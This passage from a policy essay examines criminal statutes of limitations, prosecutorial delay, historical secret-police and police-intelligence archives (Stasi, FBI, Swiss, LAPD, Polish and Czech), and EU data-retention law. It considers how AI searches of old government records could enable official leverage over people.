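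Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, raised a different problem for repose in 1897 when he asked why peace is more desirable after twenty years than before. Kitai-Sangero asks why a murderer does not deserve a fresh start the day after the killing. One possible answer is that people change. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl, and suggested that he may no longer deserve punishment. But many statutes allow only two or three years, and few people change that much in that time. The limits also protect career criminals who have not changed.

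Kitai-Sangero concludes that limitation periods mainly reflect the way public anger fades. This explains why they are longer for serious crimes and why many countries set none for murder or war crimes. Her explanation is convincing, but her test is strict, because several imperfect reasons can together support a rule that none of them would support alone. Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia do manage without limitation periods for major offences.

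### How the federal clock runs

The common law had no limitation periods, so American ones exist only where legislators have created them. The Congressional Research Service's 2017 survey, *Statute of Limitation in Federal Criminal Cases*, sets out the federal rules.

| Time to bring charges | Federal offences |
|---|---|
| 5 years | Most crimes |
| 8 years | Some terrorism offences that did not risk death or serious injury |
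| 10 years | Bank fraud, lying on loan applications, arson, many passport and citizenship offences |
| 20 years | Theft of major artworks |
| No limit | Crimes punishable by death, terrorism offences that risked death or serious injury, many sexual offences and child abductions |

The limitation period normally starts when the crime is complete. For a conspiracy that requires some act to carry it out, it starts with the last such act, so a plot that goes on for eight years can be charged up to thirteen years after it began. Some offences continue for as long as the person keeps doing, or failing to do, something. The government argued that Toussie's offence continued until he turned 26, which would have let it charge him until June 1972. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that judges should treat a crime as continuing only if the statute's wording clearly requires this or the nature of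 the crime leaves little doubt that Congress intended it. Congress later changed the rule for draft registration, and the Congressional Research Service now lists failure to register as a continuing offence, along with possessing counterfeit money and failing to pay child support.

Other rules stop or delay the clock, which lawyers call tolling. It stops for fugitives, and a court can stop it for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from abroad. If DNA testing implicates someone in a federal felony, the period runs from the test instead of the crime. A similar rule that started the clock when an AI look-back search found an offence would be dangerous, because an agency could search a critic's file after fifteen years and then have five more to bring charges. The Supreme Court rejected a rule of this kind for civil fines in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), where the securities regulator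 argued that its five years should start when it discovered a fraud.

If a court dismisses an indictment after the limitation period has ended, prosecutors also usually have six months to obtain a new one, with a separate deadline when they appeal. Comey's first case may depend on this rule. He testified to the Senate on 30 September 2020, and the grand jury indicted him on 25 September 2025, five days before the five-year period ended. The period had expired by the time the judge dismissed the case over Lindsey Halligan's appointment.

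The Justice Department says it can use the six months. It also argues that the attorney general later approved the indictment and that this approval dates back to the original filing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Comey*. Bloomberg Government's *James Comey, Letitia James Charges Dismissed by US Judge* reported that Comey's lawyer, Patrick Fitzgerald, says the indictment was void and the time has run out. The appeals court has not yet ruled. Letitia James cannot make the same argument, because the ten-year limit for her alleged offence gives prosecutors until 2030, according to the ABA Journal. If Comey wins on this point, the time limit will end the case without any judge deciding why the government brought it.

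### Waiting on purpose

A prosecutor who knows about an offence can wait until near the end of the limitation period to bring charges. In *United States v. Marion*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1971, the defendants had run a Washington business that sold intercoms and burglar alarms, allegedly by fraud. A newspaper reported on the firm in October 1967 and the firm handed over records in 1968, but the defendants were not indicted until April 1970, 38 months after the alleged scheme ended. The trial judge dismissed the charges, reasoning that the delay must have damaged the defence.

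The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that the constitutional right to a speedy trial begins only with an arrest or a formal charge, because before then the state has neither restrained people nor publicly accused them. The statute of limitations is the main protection against earlier delay. The government conceded that the Constitution would also require dismissal if prosecutors had delayed on purpose to gain a tactical advantage and had seriously damaged the defence. Three justices thought the right to a speedy trial should cover the earlier period too.

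The majority's reasoning doesn't cover people whom officials threaten in private. The Ukrainian farm chairmen whom Kuchma wanted to frighten were not under arrest or publicly accused, and the plan depended on their fear of arrest and public accusation.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Lovasco* (1977) made the exception harder to use. Lovasco admitted to postal inspectors that he had handled five guns stolen from the mail, and they had nearly all their evidence within a month. He called the inspector several times about the case, but prosecutors waited another 17 months to indict him, and by then two of his possible witnesses had died. The Court ruled against him 8–1, holding that prosecutors may wait while they investigate further, even if the delay somewhat harms the defence. It reasoned that prosecutors who couldn't wait might rush to charge people in doubtful cases or lose the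 chance to catch accomplices.

This rule is sensible when investigators are honest, but the Court largely assumed that they were. It acknowledged that the record contained no evidence of the reasons for the delay, and it accepted the government lawyers' explanation. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented for that reason. A footnote in the Court's opinion quotes the law professor Anthony Amsterdam, who listed a wish to hold a "club" over the defendant among the "sinister" motives for delay. The Court therefore knew that officials might keep charges in reserve, but it offered no way to detect this.

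Defendants have rarely won since. Most federal appeals courts require them to prove both real damage to their defence and wrongful conduct by the government. Some instead make the government justify the delay once the damage is clear, and others weigh the damage against the government's conduct. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the U.S. Department of Justice described a Michigan case in which the state blamed the delay on a shortage of laboratory technicians and the balancing approach helped the defendant.

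Tactical delay is difficult to prove because, as with selective prosecution, the evidence of motive is usually in the government's files. Evidence that the delay harmed the defense may also have been lost when a witness died. Stored records add to the difficulty because an agency may hold a file for four years before an official first searches it, and the prosecutor can then truthfully say that nobody delayed, because nobody knew what it contained. If officials only want to threaten someone with a charge, they need not bring one, so no court will examine how long they waited.

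### Barring punishment and removing knowledge

A limitation period stops a government from punishing an old offence but, unlike a retention limit, doesn't remove its record of the offence. Suppose the driver whom a city camera photographed doing 45 in a 30 zone lives in a state that allows one year to charge minor traffic offences, and the city keeps its photographs for five. After the first year the city cannot fine her, but it can still tell a newspaper what she did. If the city instead deletes the photograph after thirty days, it can still charge her during the next eleven months if it has other evidence, such as a recording from a neighbour's dashboard camera.

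A limitation period is easier to enforce than deletion. The driver can raise it in open court, and it protects her even if every copy of the photograph survives, whereas she cannot check that every copy has been deleted. But legislators can lengthen a limitation period that has not yet expired. The Congressional Research Service explains that they cannot revive one that has, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Stogner v. California* (2003). Someone with a four-year-old offence on file therefore has no guarantee that it will lapse next year. Deletion is more secure in this respect, because a new law cannot restore a file that an agency has actually destroyed.

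### After the period ends

A limitation period covers only criminal charges, so officials can still use old conduct against people in other ways, of which deportation is among the most serious. American courts treat deportation as a civil matter, so the rules against retroactive punishment do not apply to it. In *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), the Supreme Court upheld the deportation of immigrants for past membership of the Communist Party, including Luigi Mascitti, who had left the party in 1929. Congress did not make past membership a ground for deportation until 1940.

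Prosecutors have ten years to charge someone with obtaining citizenship unlawfully, but the government can sue to cancel the citizenship at any time. In 1961 the Supreme Court let it cancel the citizenship of the gangster Frank Costello, who had become a citizen in 1925 after giving his occupation as real estate when he was really a bootlegger. An agency that used AI to search millions of old immigration files could find many smaller discrepancies and choose which to pursue.

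People can also lose their work over conduct that is too old to prosecute. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss staff without proving a crime, and Lisa Cook's case shows that a president can try to remove a senior official over an allegation that has led to no charge. The American Bar Association's model rules for disciplining lawyers exempt disciplinary proceedings from all statutes of limitations. Licensing rules vary by state and trade, but a café owner whose licence is up for renewal may have more to fear from the licensing office than from a prosecutor. Legislators can set time limits outside the criminal law, as Congress did with its general five-year limit on federal civil fines.

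Limitation periods do not prevent old allegations from being made public. Fannie Mae's memo on Adam Schiff included a 2009 refinancing. The ten-year limit for charging a false statement in that loan file would normally have expired in 2019, but the allegation still damaged him when it became public in 2025.

*Statutes of Limitations Are an Essential Safeguard*, a 2016 article by the president of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), notes that courts may admit evidence of an expired offence in a trial for a more recent crime, where it can contribute to the conviction or the sentence. The article gives this as a reason why the public does not need longer limits for sexual offences. The same practice gives people who fear a search of their past a reason to worry about records too old to support a charge.

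Officials can turn an old event into a new offence by asking about it. Lying to a federal investigator is a crime with its own five-year limitation period, so a man who falsely denies something he did twelve years ago can be charged with the lie. Similarly, the first indictment of Comey concerned what he told the Senate in 2020 about his earlier dealings with the press. Even when the original conduct can no longer be prosecuted, investigators may use a file on it to decide what to ask.

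### If the evidence no longer fades

Digital records weaken the fresh-evidence argument. A photograph of a number plate is as clear after fifteen years as on the day the camera took it, and the record of a bank transfer still shows the amount and the account. If stale evidence is the main reason for limitation periods, legislators could reasonably extend them for offences that such records prove. They have already done something similar with DNA evidence.

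But most of the records that last are the government's. Kitai-Sangero makes this point about DNA, which does not change, while alibis become harder to establish with time. After fifteen years the driver may not remember that she lent her car to a friend that day, and the friend may have died. These gaps would shrink if defendants could search the same archive for evidence that helps them, so the argument from fresh evidence is weaker than it was but still has some force. The argument for prompt investigation may have become stronger, because officials who can search a file in minutes have less need for ten years to find a crime in it.

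The argument from repose does not depend on evidence. People marry, borrow money and take jobs on the assumption that their distant past is settled, and a perfect record of an old offence makes that assumption less safe. But repose gives legislators no basis for choosing between a period of three years and one of thirty, which was Holmes's complaint. It also carries little weight when a victim is still suffering. And many people do not know that they broke a rule, so a time limit gives them no peace of mind, though it does protect them from an unexpected prosecution.

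The blackmail reason for limitation periods becomes more important as records improve. When officials could find few old offences, a long limitation period gave them little extra leverage. If AI can find most old offences, each added year gives officials another year of offences to keep in reserve, provided the records survive. Kitai-Sangero objects that blackmail is already a crime, so its victims do not need the protection of a statute of limitations. That is a fair objection for private blackmail but much less convincing when the blackmailer is an official.

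Even with a time limit, an official can still threaten people in other ways, such as with deportation or a leak to the press, and the limit does little for people who break the rules every year. Most people would accept some risk of official blackmail for the chance to convict murderers and child abusers, and American legislators have largely removed the limits for those crimes. Limits for misdemeanours are usually between one and three years already. The hardest choices concern offences in between, such as fraud and false statements, which leave plenty of digital evidence and carry penalties heavy enough to frighten a builder or a senator. Prosecutors have the best case for more time on these offences, but an official could also use them most easily as a threat.

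## What secret-police and police-intelligence archives show

An official who wants to hold an old offence over someone must keep a record of it and be able to find it. Police organisations did this on paper for much of the twentieth century, and some of their archives are now open. Files from East Germany, the United States and Switzerland show how officials used records on people they had already singled out, often without going to court.

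### The Stasi's card indexes

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was East Germany's secret police from 1950 until the regime collapsed in 1989. To check whether it already held anything on a person, an officer first searched an index called F 16, which listed people under their real names and gave each entry a registration number. A second index, F 22, listed cases under the same numbers. The Bundesarchiv's *Sources in the Federal Archives Stasi Records Archive* explains that the two indexes together lead to the files. F 22 cards gave an informer's code name but not his real one, so a clerk who saw only one index could not tell who he was. This split was a crude access rule that protected informers from the Stasi's own staff.

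F 16 holds more than five million cards, about a million of them for people in West Germany and West Berlin, according to the Stasi Records Archive's *Access for Private Individuals*. Many cards record only a routine security check. The surviving files measure 111 kilometres, according to the archive's *About the Archives*.

If a metre of shelf holds 8,000 sheets with 250 words on each, the Stasi archive contains about 220 billion words. Reading it once would take 15 million hours, about a month's work for all 85,000 of the Stasi's regular staff, and they would have to reread it for every new question. The Stasi used indexes to avoid this, but officers could only search them by name or number, so they could not find out which of five million people had once mentioned buying Western currency. At $1 per million words, a language model could read the whole archive for about $220,000, though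 scanning the paper first would probably cost far more.

### Recruiting informers

Most of the information in the Stasi's files came from informers, ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) estimate in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* that there were about 142,000 informers in the 1980s. Archivists count about 189,000 in 1989, and more than 600,000 since 1950, in their introduction to the Stasi's last guideline on informers, *Richtlinie 1/79 für die Arbeit mit Inoffiziellen Mitarbeitern und Gesellschaftlichen Mitarbeitern* (1979). Estimates vary with the categories counted.

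Guideline 1/79 gave officers three grounds for recruiting someone. Felber (1985), a thesis by a Stasi officer, lists the first two as political conviction and personal needs or interests. The third was a wish to make amends or protect oneself, and officers used compromising material to prompt it. Suppose a shop manager had sold scarce goods on the side. An officer would first check him in secret and write a proposal covering the grounds, the planned conversation and what to do if he refused. A superior had to approve it. The officer would then let the manager see that the Stasi knew about the sales and suggest that he could make amends by helping. The manager was to feel, as far as possible, that he had chosen freely. If he agreed, he normally signed a pledge and picked a code name, and the record of his sales stayed on file.

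The Stasi used compromising material to recruit informers less often than its reputation suggests. Manfred Hempel, a senior officer, surveyed informers in the 1960s for a doctorate at the ministry's own law school and found that recruiters had used such material on only 2.5 per cent of them. At that rate, they would have used it on about 15,000 of the 600,000 informers, but this is a rough guess because recruiters relied on coercion more in the 1950s and 1960s than later.

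Yet 45 per cent of the same informers said they agreed at least partly because of pressure or fear. One said he had accepted to avoid difficulties. Another first thought the officers wanted to pin something on him. Nobody had threatened most of them, but they did not know what the Stasi had on them or might do with it, so they assumed the worst. The true share may be higher, because the informers were answering their own secret police and had good reason to claim conviction instead.

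People who informed out of fear were also poor informers. Of the informers who thought they had agreed freely, 76 per cent were willing to continue without reservation, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. Hempel warned that pressure does not usually produce lasting obedience. An informer had to keep supplying useful reports, whereas the Russian firms in Ledeneva's work and the farm chairmen in Darden's only had to stay loyal.

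### Disruption in place of trials

Guideline 1/76 governed the Stasi's "operational cases", which were investigations of suspected opponents. Under the guideline, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Stasi Richtlinien* (1976), officers were to identify people in each priority area who had influence over the area's work, had attracted earlier reports or might interest an enemy. Selecting people by influence meant choosing the person before identifying an offence.

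A Stasi case usually began with a hint that the person had broken East German law, according to Stasi Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection. Such hints were easy to find because the criminal code punished "subversive agitation" and disparaging the state in public. Officers then gathered information on the suspect's family, friends and colleagues and drew up a plan of action. The plan could lead to arrest or to *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), which in practice meant wrecking someone's life while concealing who was doing it.

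Officers spread rumours that mixed true, embarrassing details with plausible lies, sometimes including the lie that a dissident was himself an informer. They arranged for dissidents to fail at work and set friends against each other. Lichter and colleagues recount that students lost university places and employees lost promotions or jobs. Relatives often suffered too. Because the damage looked like bad luck or a colleague's malice, the victim had no decision to appeal.

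The Stasi continued to prosecute opponents, and historians estimate that East Germany held around 200,000 political prisoners over forty years. But in the 1970s the regime wanted recognition and trade from the West, and foreign journalists could report the name and sentence of anyone put on trial. *Zersetzung* avoided that publicity but required far more knowledge about the victim than a trial did, which the Stasi got from its files.

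### What informers did to the places they lived in

Lichter and colleagues tried to measure the lasting effects of Stasi surveillance by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. East Germany ran almost everything from Berlin, but the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to watch their territory, so two such counties could be much alike and still have very different numbers of informers. Simply comparing places with many and few informers would prove little, because the Stasi may have recruited more people where the opposition was stronger or the economy different.

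The study compares such counties. To exclude the effect of local reasons for recruiting, it predicts each county's informer density from the average density of the other counties in its district, and uses only the variation that this average explains. The outcomes come from a household survey that began interviewing East Germans in June 1990. It covers people then below retirement age, grouped by the county where they lived before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they later moved.

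In the average county, 0.38 per cent of the population were active informers, and the range ran from 0.12 to 1.03 per cent. An increase of one standard deviation, about 14 more informers per 10,000 people, had these effects after reunification:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Cooperative behaviour towards others | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
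| Monthly income | €84 lower |
| Time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |

People from the more heavily watched counties also took less interest in politics and were less likely to work for themselves. The effects on trust and political engagement came before the economic ones, which is consistent with distrust causing some of the economic harm. The version of the study that Lichter and colleagues published in an economics journal in 2021 has the same main findings.

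The approach is convincing, but it depends on the two sides of a border differing in little besides the Stasi. Planners considered industry when they drew the districts in 1952, and the study controls for this but does not rule it out. The survey also first asked about trust in strangers in 2003, when many East Germans had read their files and learned which friends had reported on them. The study therefore cannot separate the harm of being spied on from the harm of finding out. It also cannot isolate the effect of keeping records, because a neighbour who informs does damage even if the Stasi destroys his reports.

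### Hoover's FBI

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until he died in 1972. A Senate committee under Frank Church then examined the files, and its report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), listed over 480,000 headquarters files on "subversion" and over 33,000 on "extremism". Between 1955 and 1975 the FBI carried out 740,000 investigations of subversion and 190,000 of extremism. Its targets included the women's liberation movement, conservative Christian groups, opponents of the Vietnam War and Martin Luther King.

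Hardly any of this led to a trial. The committee noted that the FBI had opened more than 500,000 subversion investigations since 1960, but the government had prosecuted nobody since 1957 under the laws against planning or advocating its overthrow. The FBI used the information in other ways, and once kept a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. It carried out more than 2,300 covert actions under its COINTELPRO programme from 1956 to 1971, such as sending anonymous letters to employers and spouses. In November 1964 it sent King a tape made with microphones hidden in hotel rooms, together with an anonymous letter that he took as a demand to kill himself. The tape was supposed to prove adultery, which prosecutors almost never pursued, but such material can ruin someone even if it shows no crime that anybody would charge.

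The IRS came closer to choosing a person and then looking for an offence. Between 1969 and 1973 it built intelligence files on more than 11,000 individuals and groups, and the committee found that the agency had started tax investigations on political grounds.

Hoover also kept "Official and Confidential" files in his own office, some of them on presidents and members of Congress. William Sullivan, once his head of domestic intelligence, later said that when the FBI learned something embarrassing about a senator, an agent would tell him and promise that nobody else would hear of it. Sullivan was a hostile witness because Hoover had forced him out, but his account is consistent with the existence of the files.

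After Hoover's death, his secretary destroyed a separate set of papers that she described as personal. The Church Committee obtained the results of an internal FBI inquiry into what had happened to the files, but nobody can now check whether the papers were personal. When the people who made records delete them without outside oversight, the deletion protects those people at least as well as it protects their targets.

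In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that required specific facts pointing to violence and a breach of federal law before agents could open a full domestic security investigation. The FBI had lacked such a requirement under Hoover. In a follow-up review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the scope of the FBI's domestic intelligence work had changed significantly since 1974. Later attorneys general had the power to loosen the guidelines and did so.

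### Switzerland's secret files

The Swiss federal police kept about 900,000 index cards, although Switzerland was not a one-party state and had no equivalent of J. Edgar Hoover. The files came to light by accident. The justice minister, Elisabeth Kopp, resigned over a phone call in which she had warned her husband about an investigation involving his company. Parliament then set up a commission to look into her department, and the commission reported the files in November 1989.

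According to Hirter's (1989) summary in *Bericht der PUK zur systematischen Sammlung von Fichen im Schweizer Staatsschutz*, about a quarter of the cards concerned Swiss citizens living in the country, another quarter resident foreigners, a tenth organisations, and the rest foreigners living abroad. If each card stood for one living person, the police would have had cards on roughly one Swiss citizen in 25 and one resident foreigner in five. The real shares were lower because many cards were old and their subjects had died or moved away.

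Entries came from federal, cantonal and foreign police, and some from anonymous letters. The police did not check the entries or delete them after a set time, so the cards were full of trivia and mistakes. One famous entry recorded that a woman liked a beer in the evening. A man who had rented rooms from a firm of architects told Swissinfo that he had talked openly with them and that they had passed everything on to the police.

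In March 1990, 35,000 people demonstrated in Bern to demand the abolition of the secret police, according to Swissinfo's *Snooping scandal leads to police shake-up*. More than 300,000 people asked to see their cards. Indexes that the commission had missed later turned up, and the Swiss Parliament's *Evénements survenus au DFJP* (1990) records the debate on a supplementary report about them.

Swiss police kept files on lawful activity without a dictator ordering them to. *Fichiert und archiviert*, a study of the files from 1960 to 1990, attributes this to a narrow idea of politics that was common in the country, in which citizens took part by voting and any other opposition looked like a threat to the state. The police therefore acted in good conscience, and courts had no chance to correct them because nobody was on trial.

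Switzerland's later experience suggests that rules alone are not enough. The country passed a state security law that required checks on what the security service could store. In 2010 a parliamentary oversight body reported that a newer database held records on 200,000 people, and that the service had skipped the required checks for more than half of them. Swissinfo (2010) quotes warnings that much of the data was irrelevant or wrong. The overseers found the breach because they had the power to inspect the service's records, but by then it had gone on for years.

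### The Los Angeles files that survived

Los Angeles tried deleting police intelligence records. In 1975 its Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the police, announced the destruction of about two million cards on some 55,000 people and groups. The police unit responsible, the Public Disorder Intelligence Division, kept watching left-wing groups, critics of the police and local politicians.

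In 1983 it emerged that Jay Paul, a detective in the Los Angeles Police Department's Public Disorder Intelligence Division, had kept boxes of intelligence files that should have been destroyed. He had also been giving information to Western Goals, a private right-wing foundation that was building a database on supposed subversives, using a computer in his wife's law office. The city disbanded the division that year. In 1984 it paid $1.8 million to settle a lawsuit by people and groups the police had spied on.

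The order failed because it relied on officers to hand over everything they had, and nobody outside the unit could list those files. It also could not reach a private foundation. A detective keeping digital files would not need physical storage such as boxes or a garage.

Prosecutors might never see such material because of how the department's present rules define intelligence work. The LAPD's *Major Crimes Division Standards and Procedures* describes an intelligence investigation as one that focuses more on the goals or potential of a person or group than on specific crimes, and that does not aim at arrest and prosecution. That description is reasonable, since police try to stop attacks before they happen, but it also means that a defendant seldom gets the chance to ask for the files.

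### Opening the Stasi archive

As the East German regime lost power in late 1989, Stasi officers shredded and tore up files, and citizens occupied the offices to stop them. Many wanted the records kept so that victims could learn what had been done to them and courts could punish those responsible. Others wanted them destroyed. Lothar de Maizière, the last East German prime minister, warned of murder if people learned who had betrayed them, and some West German leaders also preferred to keep the files closed.

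The activists did agree to destroy one set of records, the Stasi's magnetic tapes, which held computer-searchable personal data. In February 1990 the Round Table, where opposition groups negotiated with the government, approved wiping the tapes for fear that another intelligence service would get hold of them. Paper seemed safer because it was slow to use, but scanning and language models have since weakened that assumption.

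The exposures began before there was any law. Days before the first free election in March 1990, newspapers revealed that Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer who led one of the parties allied to Helmut Kohl, had been an informer. Gieseke, a historian of the Stasi, shows that as early as 29 January a West German intelligence office had given a minister in the state of Hesse a defector's list of 23 prominent informers that included Schnur. For six weeks, a few people in the West therefore had information, unknown to the public, that could end his candidacy for prime minister.

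The Stasi Records Act, in force since the end of December 1991, kept the archive and restricted its use. It handed the files to an independent agency, which became part of the Federal Archives in 2021. Its main rules turn on who is asking:

- Anyone may ask whether the Stasi held information about them and read it. The agency blacks out details about other people, as the Stasi Records Archive explains, but a person the Stasi spied on can learn the informers' real names.
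- Former officers and informers have much narrower rights, and normally cannot read the reports they wrote about others.
- Researchers and journalists get access under conditions that protect victims' privacy.
- Public employers may check whether candidates for certain posts worked for the Stasi. The time limit on these checks was originally 2006, and parliament has extended it several times, most recently to 2030.
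- Police and prosecutors may use the files only for listed purposes, mainly crimes connected with the regime and other very serious offences. Intelligence services may hardly use them at all.

If the Stasi gathered information by spying on a person, the Act also forbids anyone to use it to that person's disadvantage, with a narrow exception where the files show that the person has made a false statement. A prosecutor who finds proof in a Stasi file that a dissident once smuggled Western books cannot use it against him. American law has no general rule like this for material the government collected lawfully or bought.

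In 2000, during a scandal over secret donations to Kohl's party, the agency proposed to release transcripts of conversations that the Stasi had tapped while he was chancellor. People with a legitimate interest in investigating wrongdoing wanted to search these illegally made records because they might have held evidence about the donations. Kohl sued, and in 2002 the Federal Administrative Court blocked the release. Parliament then amended the Act to give researchers somewhat more access. The case shows that a ban on using files against the people in them protects powerful politicians as well as former dissidents, which is a real drawback.

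More than three million requests to read personal files followed, and the wave of revenge that de Maizière feared never came. This is good evidence for opening files to the people in them, at least after a regime has fallen and when an agency with its own staff controls the archive. It is weaker evidence for opening the files of an active police force that must still protect its informers.

### Old files as new weapons in Poland and Czechoslovakia

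Lustration, the vetting of officials for past collaboration, turned some archives back into political weapons. Poland opened its files late and in bursts. In June 1992 the interior minister, Antoni Macierewicz, sent parliament a list of 64 politicians whom the communist secret police had registered as collaborators, including President Lech Wałęsa, the former leader of the Solidarity trade union. The government fell the same night. Supporters called the list honest and overdue, while opponents saw a failing government trying to bring down its rivals with it.

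A 1997 law made vetting more orderly. Candidates and senior officials had to declare whether they had collaborated, and they lost their office only if they lied. Because those who confessed could stay, the files lost most of their value for blackmail. In 2005, however, a journalist, Bronisław Wildstein, copied an index of about 160,000 names from the institute that holds the archive, and it spread across the internet. The index listed secret police officers, informers and people the police had merely considered recruiting, and readers could not tell which was which.

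Politicians then tried to extend vetting to as many as 700,000 people, including journalists and academics. When the Constitutional Tribunal met to judge the new law in May 2007, a member of parliament from the ruling party produced papers from the archive about two of the judges, who then had to leave the case. The remaining judges struck down much of the law. This is close to the look-back search that worries critics of AI, because someone looked up particular judges when their votes mattered, although the material concerned old registrations rather than crimes.

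Czechoslovakia's 1991 law was harsher and more automatic. It barred people from many senior posts if the old secret police had listed them as collaborators, without requiring evidence that they had harmed anyone. It also covered people listed only as candidates for recruitment, some of whom never knew they were listed, until the Constitutional Court struck out that part in 1992. Jan Kavan, an exile who returned after the revolution, fought an accusation of collaboration for about five years before a court cleared him. He later became Czech foreign minister.

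An entry in an index is weak evidence of what a person did. Officers had reasons to exaggerate their success, and *Aktenlage*, a collection edited by Henke and Engelmann, includes an essay on how the interests of the officer writing a report make it hard to interpret. An AI system that summarised such files would restate an officer's exaggeration in a clear sentence and might leave out the reason to doubt it.

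Defenders of vetting make a serious argument that if the state had kept its files shut, former officers who remembered the contents could have blackmailed ministers. Destroying all the files would have left the officers' memories and private copies as the only source. Something like this happened in Poland, where the secret police burned many files in 1989 and 1990. Czesław Kiszczak, the last communist interior minister, kept documents at home until he died in 2015, and his widow then tried to sell them. They included a signed pledge to inform that experts attributed to Wałęsa, who denies it.

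### Staff, courts and deletion

Wolfgang Schmidt, a former Stasi lieutenant colonel, said of the American electronic surveillance revealed in 2013, "For us, this would have been a dream come true" (quoted in Spiekermann 2014, *The Stasi and the HV A*). He also argued that Western services were structured no differently from his own. Roland Jahn, a former East German dissident who headed the Stasi files agency, rejected the comparison. Jahn was right that East Germans had no free press, independent courts or elections with which to fight back, but Schmidt's remark about the technology can still be true.

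The Stasi needed about one full-time employee for every 190 inhabitants. The United States would need about 1.8 million to match that ratio, roughly fifty times the FBI's present staff. Such a payroll is expensive and hard to hide, which has limited surveillance in countries that can choose how to spend their money. The Swiss case shows the danger of relying too much on this limit. A modest police service filled 900,000 cards because writing a line on a card takes little work. Checking the lines, connecting them and acting on more than a few would have taken much more work, and AI reduces the work those tasks require.

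Limitation periods and the rules on selective prosecution would have made little difference in any of the four archives, because so much of the harm was done without criminal charges. They would not have helped King with the tape, a Swiss teacher passed over for a job or an East German student refused a university place. In principle, a retention limit would protect people better in such cases, since it removes the material regardless of how an official intends to use it.

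How much a retention limit helps depends on who can enforce it. A retention law in East Germany would have been useless, because the Stasi answered to the party leadership and no court could inspect its files. In Switzerland, a rule that removed entries after a few years would probably have emptied most of the index, since officials there broadly obeyed the law and the cards were old, trivial and of little use. Hoover's FBI might have complied for the ordinary files in its central registry, but he kept the most dangerous ones in his own office, beyond the reach of a deletion schedule run by his subordinates.

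## European law on how long the state may keep records

In the European Union, two laws limit how long public authorities may store information about people, and regulators and courts can order the authorities to erase it. No outside body had that power over the Stasi or Hoover's FBI. The Court of Justice of the EU, in Luxembourg, interprets the two laws. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints against 46 countries, including non-EU members such as Britain and Switzerland.

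### The general rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to companies and to much of what public bodies do. An organisation must state why it collects personal data and may not later use the data in a way that conflicts with that purpose (purpose limitation). It must also hold no more data than the purpose requires (data minimisation) and keep data that identifies people no longer than the purpose requires (storage limitation). Personal data includes any information about an identifiable person, so the rules also cover derived data, such as a note that a driver often speeds.

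The GDPR sets no fixed number of days or years for keeping records. Britain kept the same wording after leaving the EU, and its data protection regulator, the ICO, gives examples of how it applies. A bank may need footage from a cash machine for several weeks, because customers may not notice a fraud until their statement arrives. A pub needs its footage for a much shorter time, because it learns of most incidents quickly. Neither may keep footage indefinitely "just in case".

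The permitted time therefore depends heavily on the purpose. A city that runs cameras to study congestion would struggle to justify keeping number plates for even a week. If it runs them to enforce speed limits, it can argue for keeping photographs of speeding cars until the limitation period ends, but it would still have no good reason to keep photographs of other cars.

These rules have exceptions. Organisations may keep data indefinitely for public archives, research or statistics, but the ICO warns that they cannot use data kept this way for decisions about particular people, a restriction similar to the German rule on Stasi files. Other laws may require them to keep records, such as accounts for the tax office. National legislators can also narrow people's rights under the GDPR for policing, taxation or public security. The GDPR does not cover national security.

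### The rules for police and prosecutors

A separate law, Directive 2016/680, governs the police, prosecutors and other authorities when they handle data to prevent or punish crime. A directive sets goals that each country must write into its own law. This one repeats the GDPR's principles in slightly looser terms. For example, police data must be "not excessive", while the GDPR limits data to what is necessary. Article 5 requires each country to set time limits for erasing data or for periodically reviewing whether the police still need it. A country can therefore comply by requiring periodic reviews, without setting a date by which a record must be erased.

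The directive also requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between data on suspects, convicted people, victims and witnesses. Police may process data on political opinions, race, health or biometrics only where strictly necessary. But they may reuse data from one investigation in another if national law allows it and the new use is necessary and proportionate, so a photograph from a burglary inquiry could support a motoring charge.

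Article 25 comes closest to regulating look-back searches. Police computer systems must log each time someone consults, changes, discloses, combines or erases personal data. For consultations and disclosures, the log must make it possible to establish the date, time and justification and, as far as possible, the person responsible. Countries could delay this for systems set up before May 2016, in exceptional cases until May 2026.

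A log of this kind would help a driver who suspects that an official looked her up because of her campaign. But the directive only requires police to show the logs to the regulator on request, and nobody has to read them routinely. The software may accept "investigation" as an officer's reason for a search. Police can also refuse to tell people what records they hold on them if answering might harm an inquiry.

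### Old files on political activity

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to respect for private life, though the convention has no clause on databases. According to a summary of the case law by the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the convention, a police force or security service interferes with that right merely by storing information about someone's private life. The state must then show that the storage is allowed by law and necessary in a democratic society.

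In *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v. Sweden* (2006), the court applied this test to files much like the Swiss ones. Five Swedes had learned that the security police held information on them. Ingrid Segerstedt-Wiberg, a former Liberal member of parliament, was in the files because of bomb threats in 1990. The court accepted that the police could keep that record, but it ruled for the other four. One entry concerned a political meeting in Warsaw in 1967. Another recorded an allegation that a man had advocated violent resistance to the police at demonstrations in 1969. Two men were in the files for belonging to a small communist party whose programme endorsed revolution. The court held that the programme alone did not prove the men dangerous, and that keeping such old information also infringed their freedom of expression and association. All five lacked an effective way to get the files destroyed.

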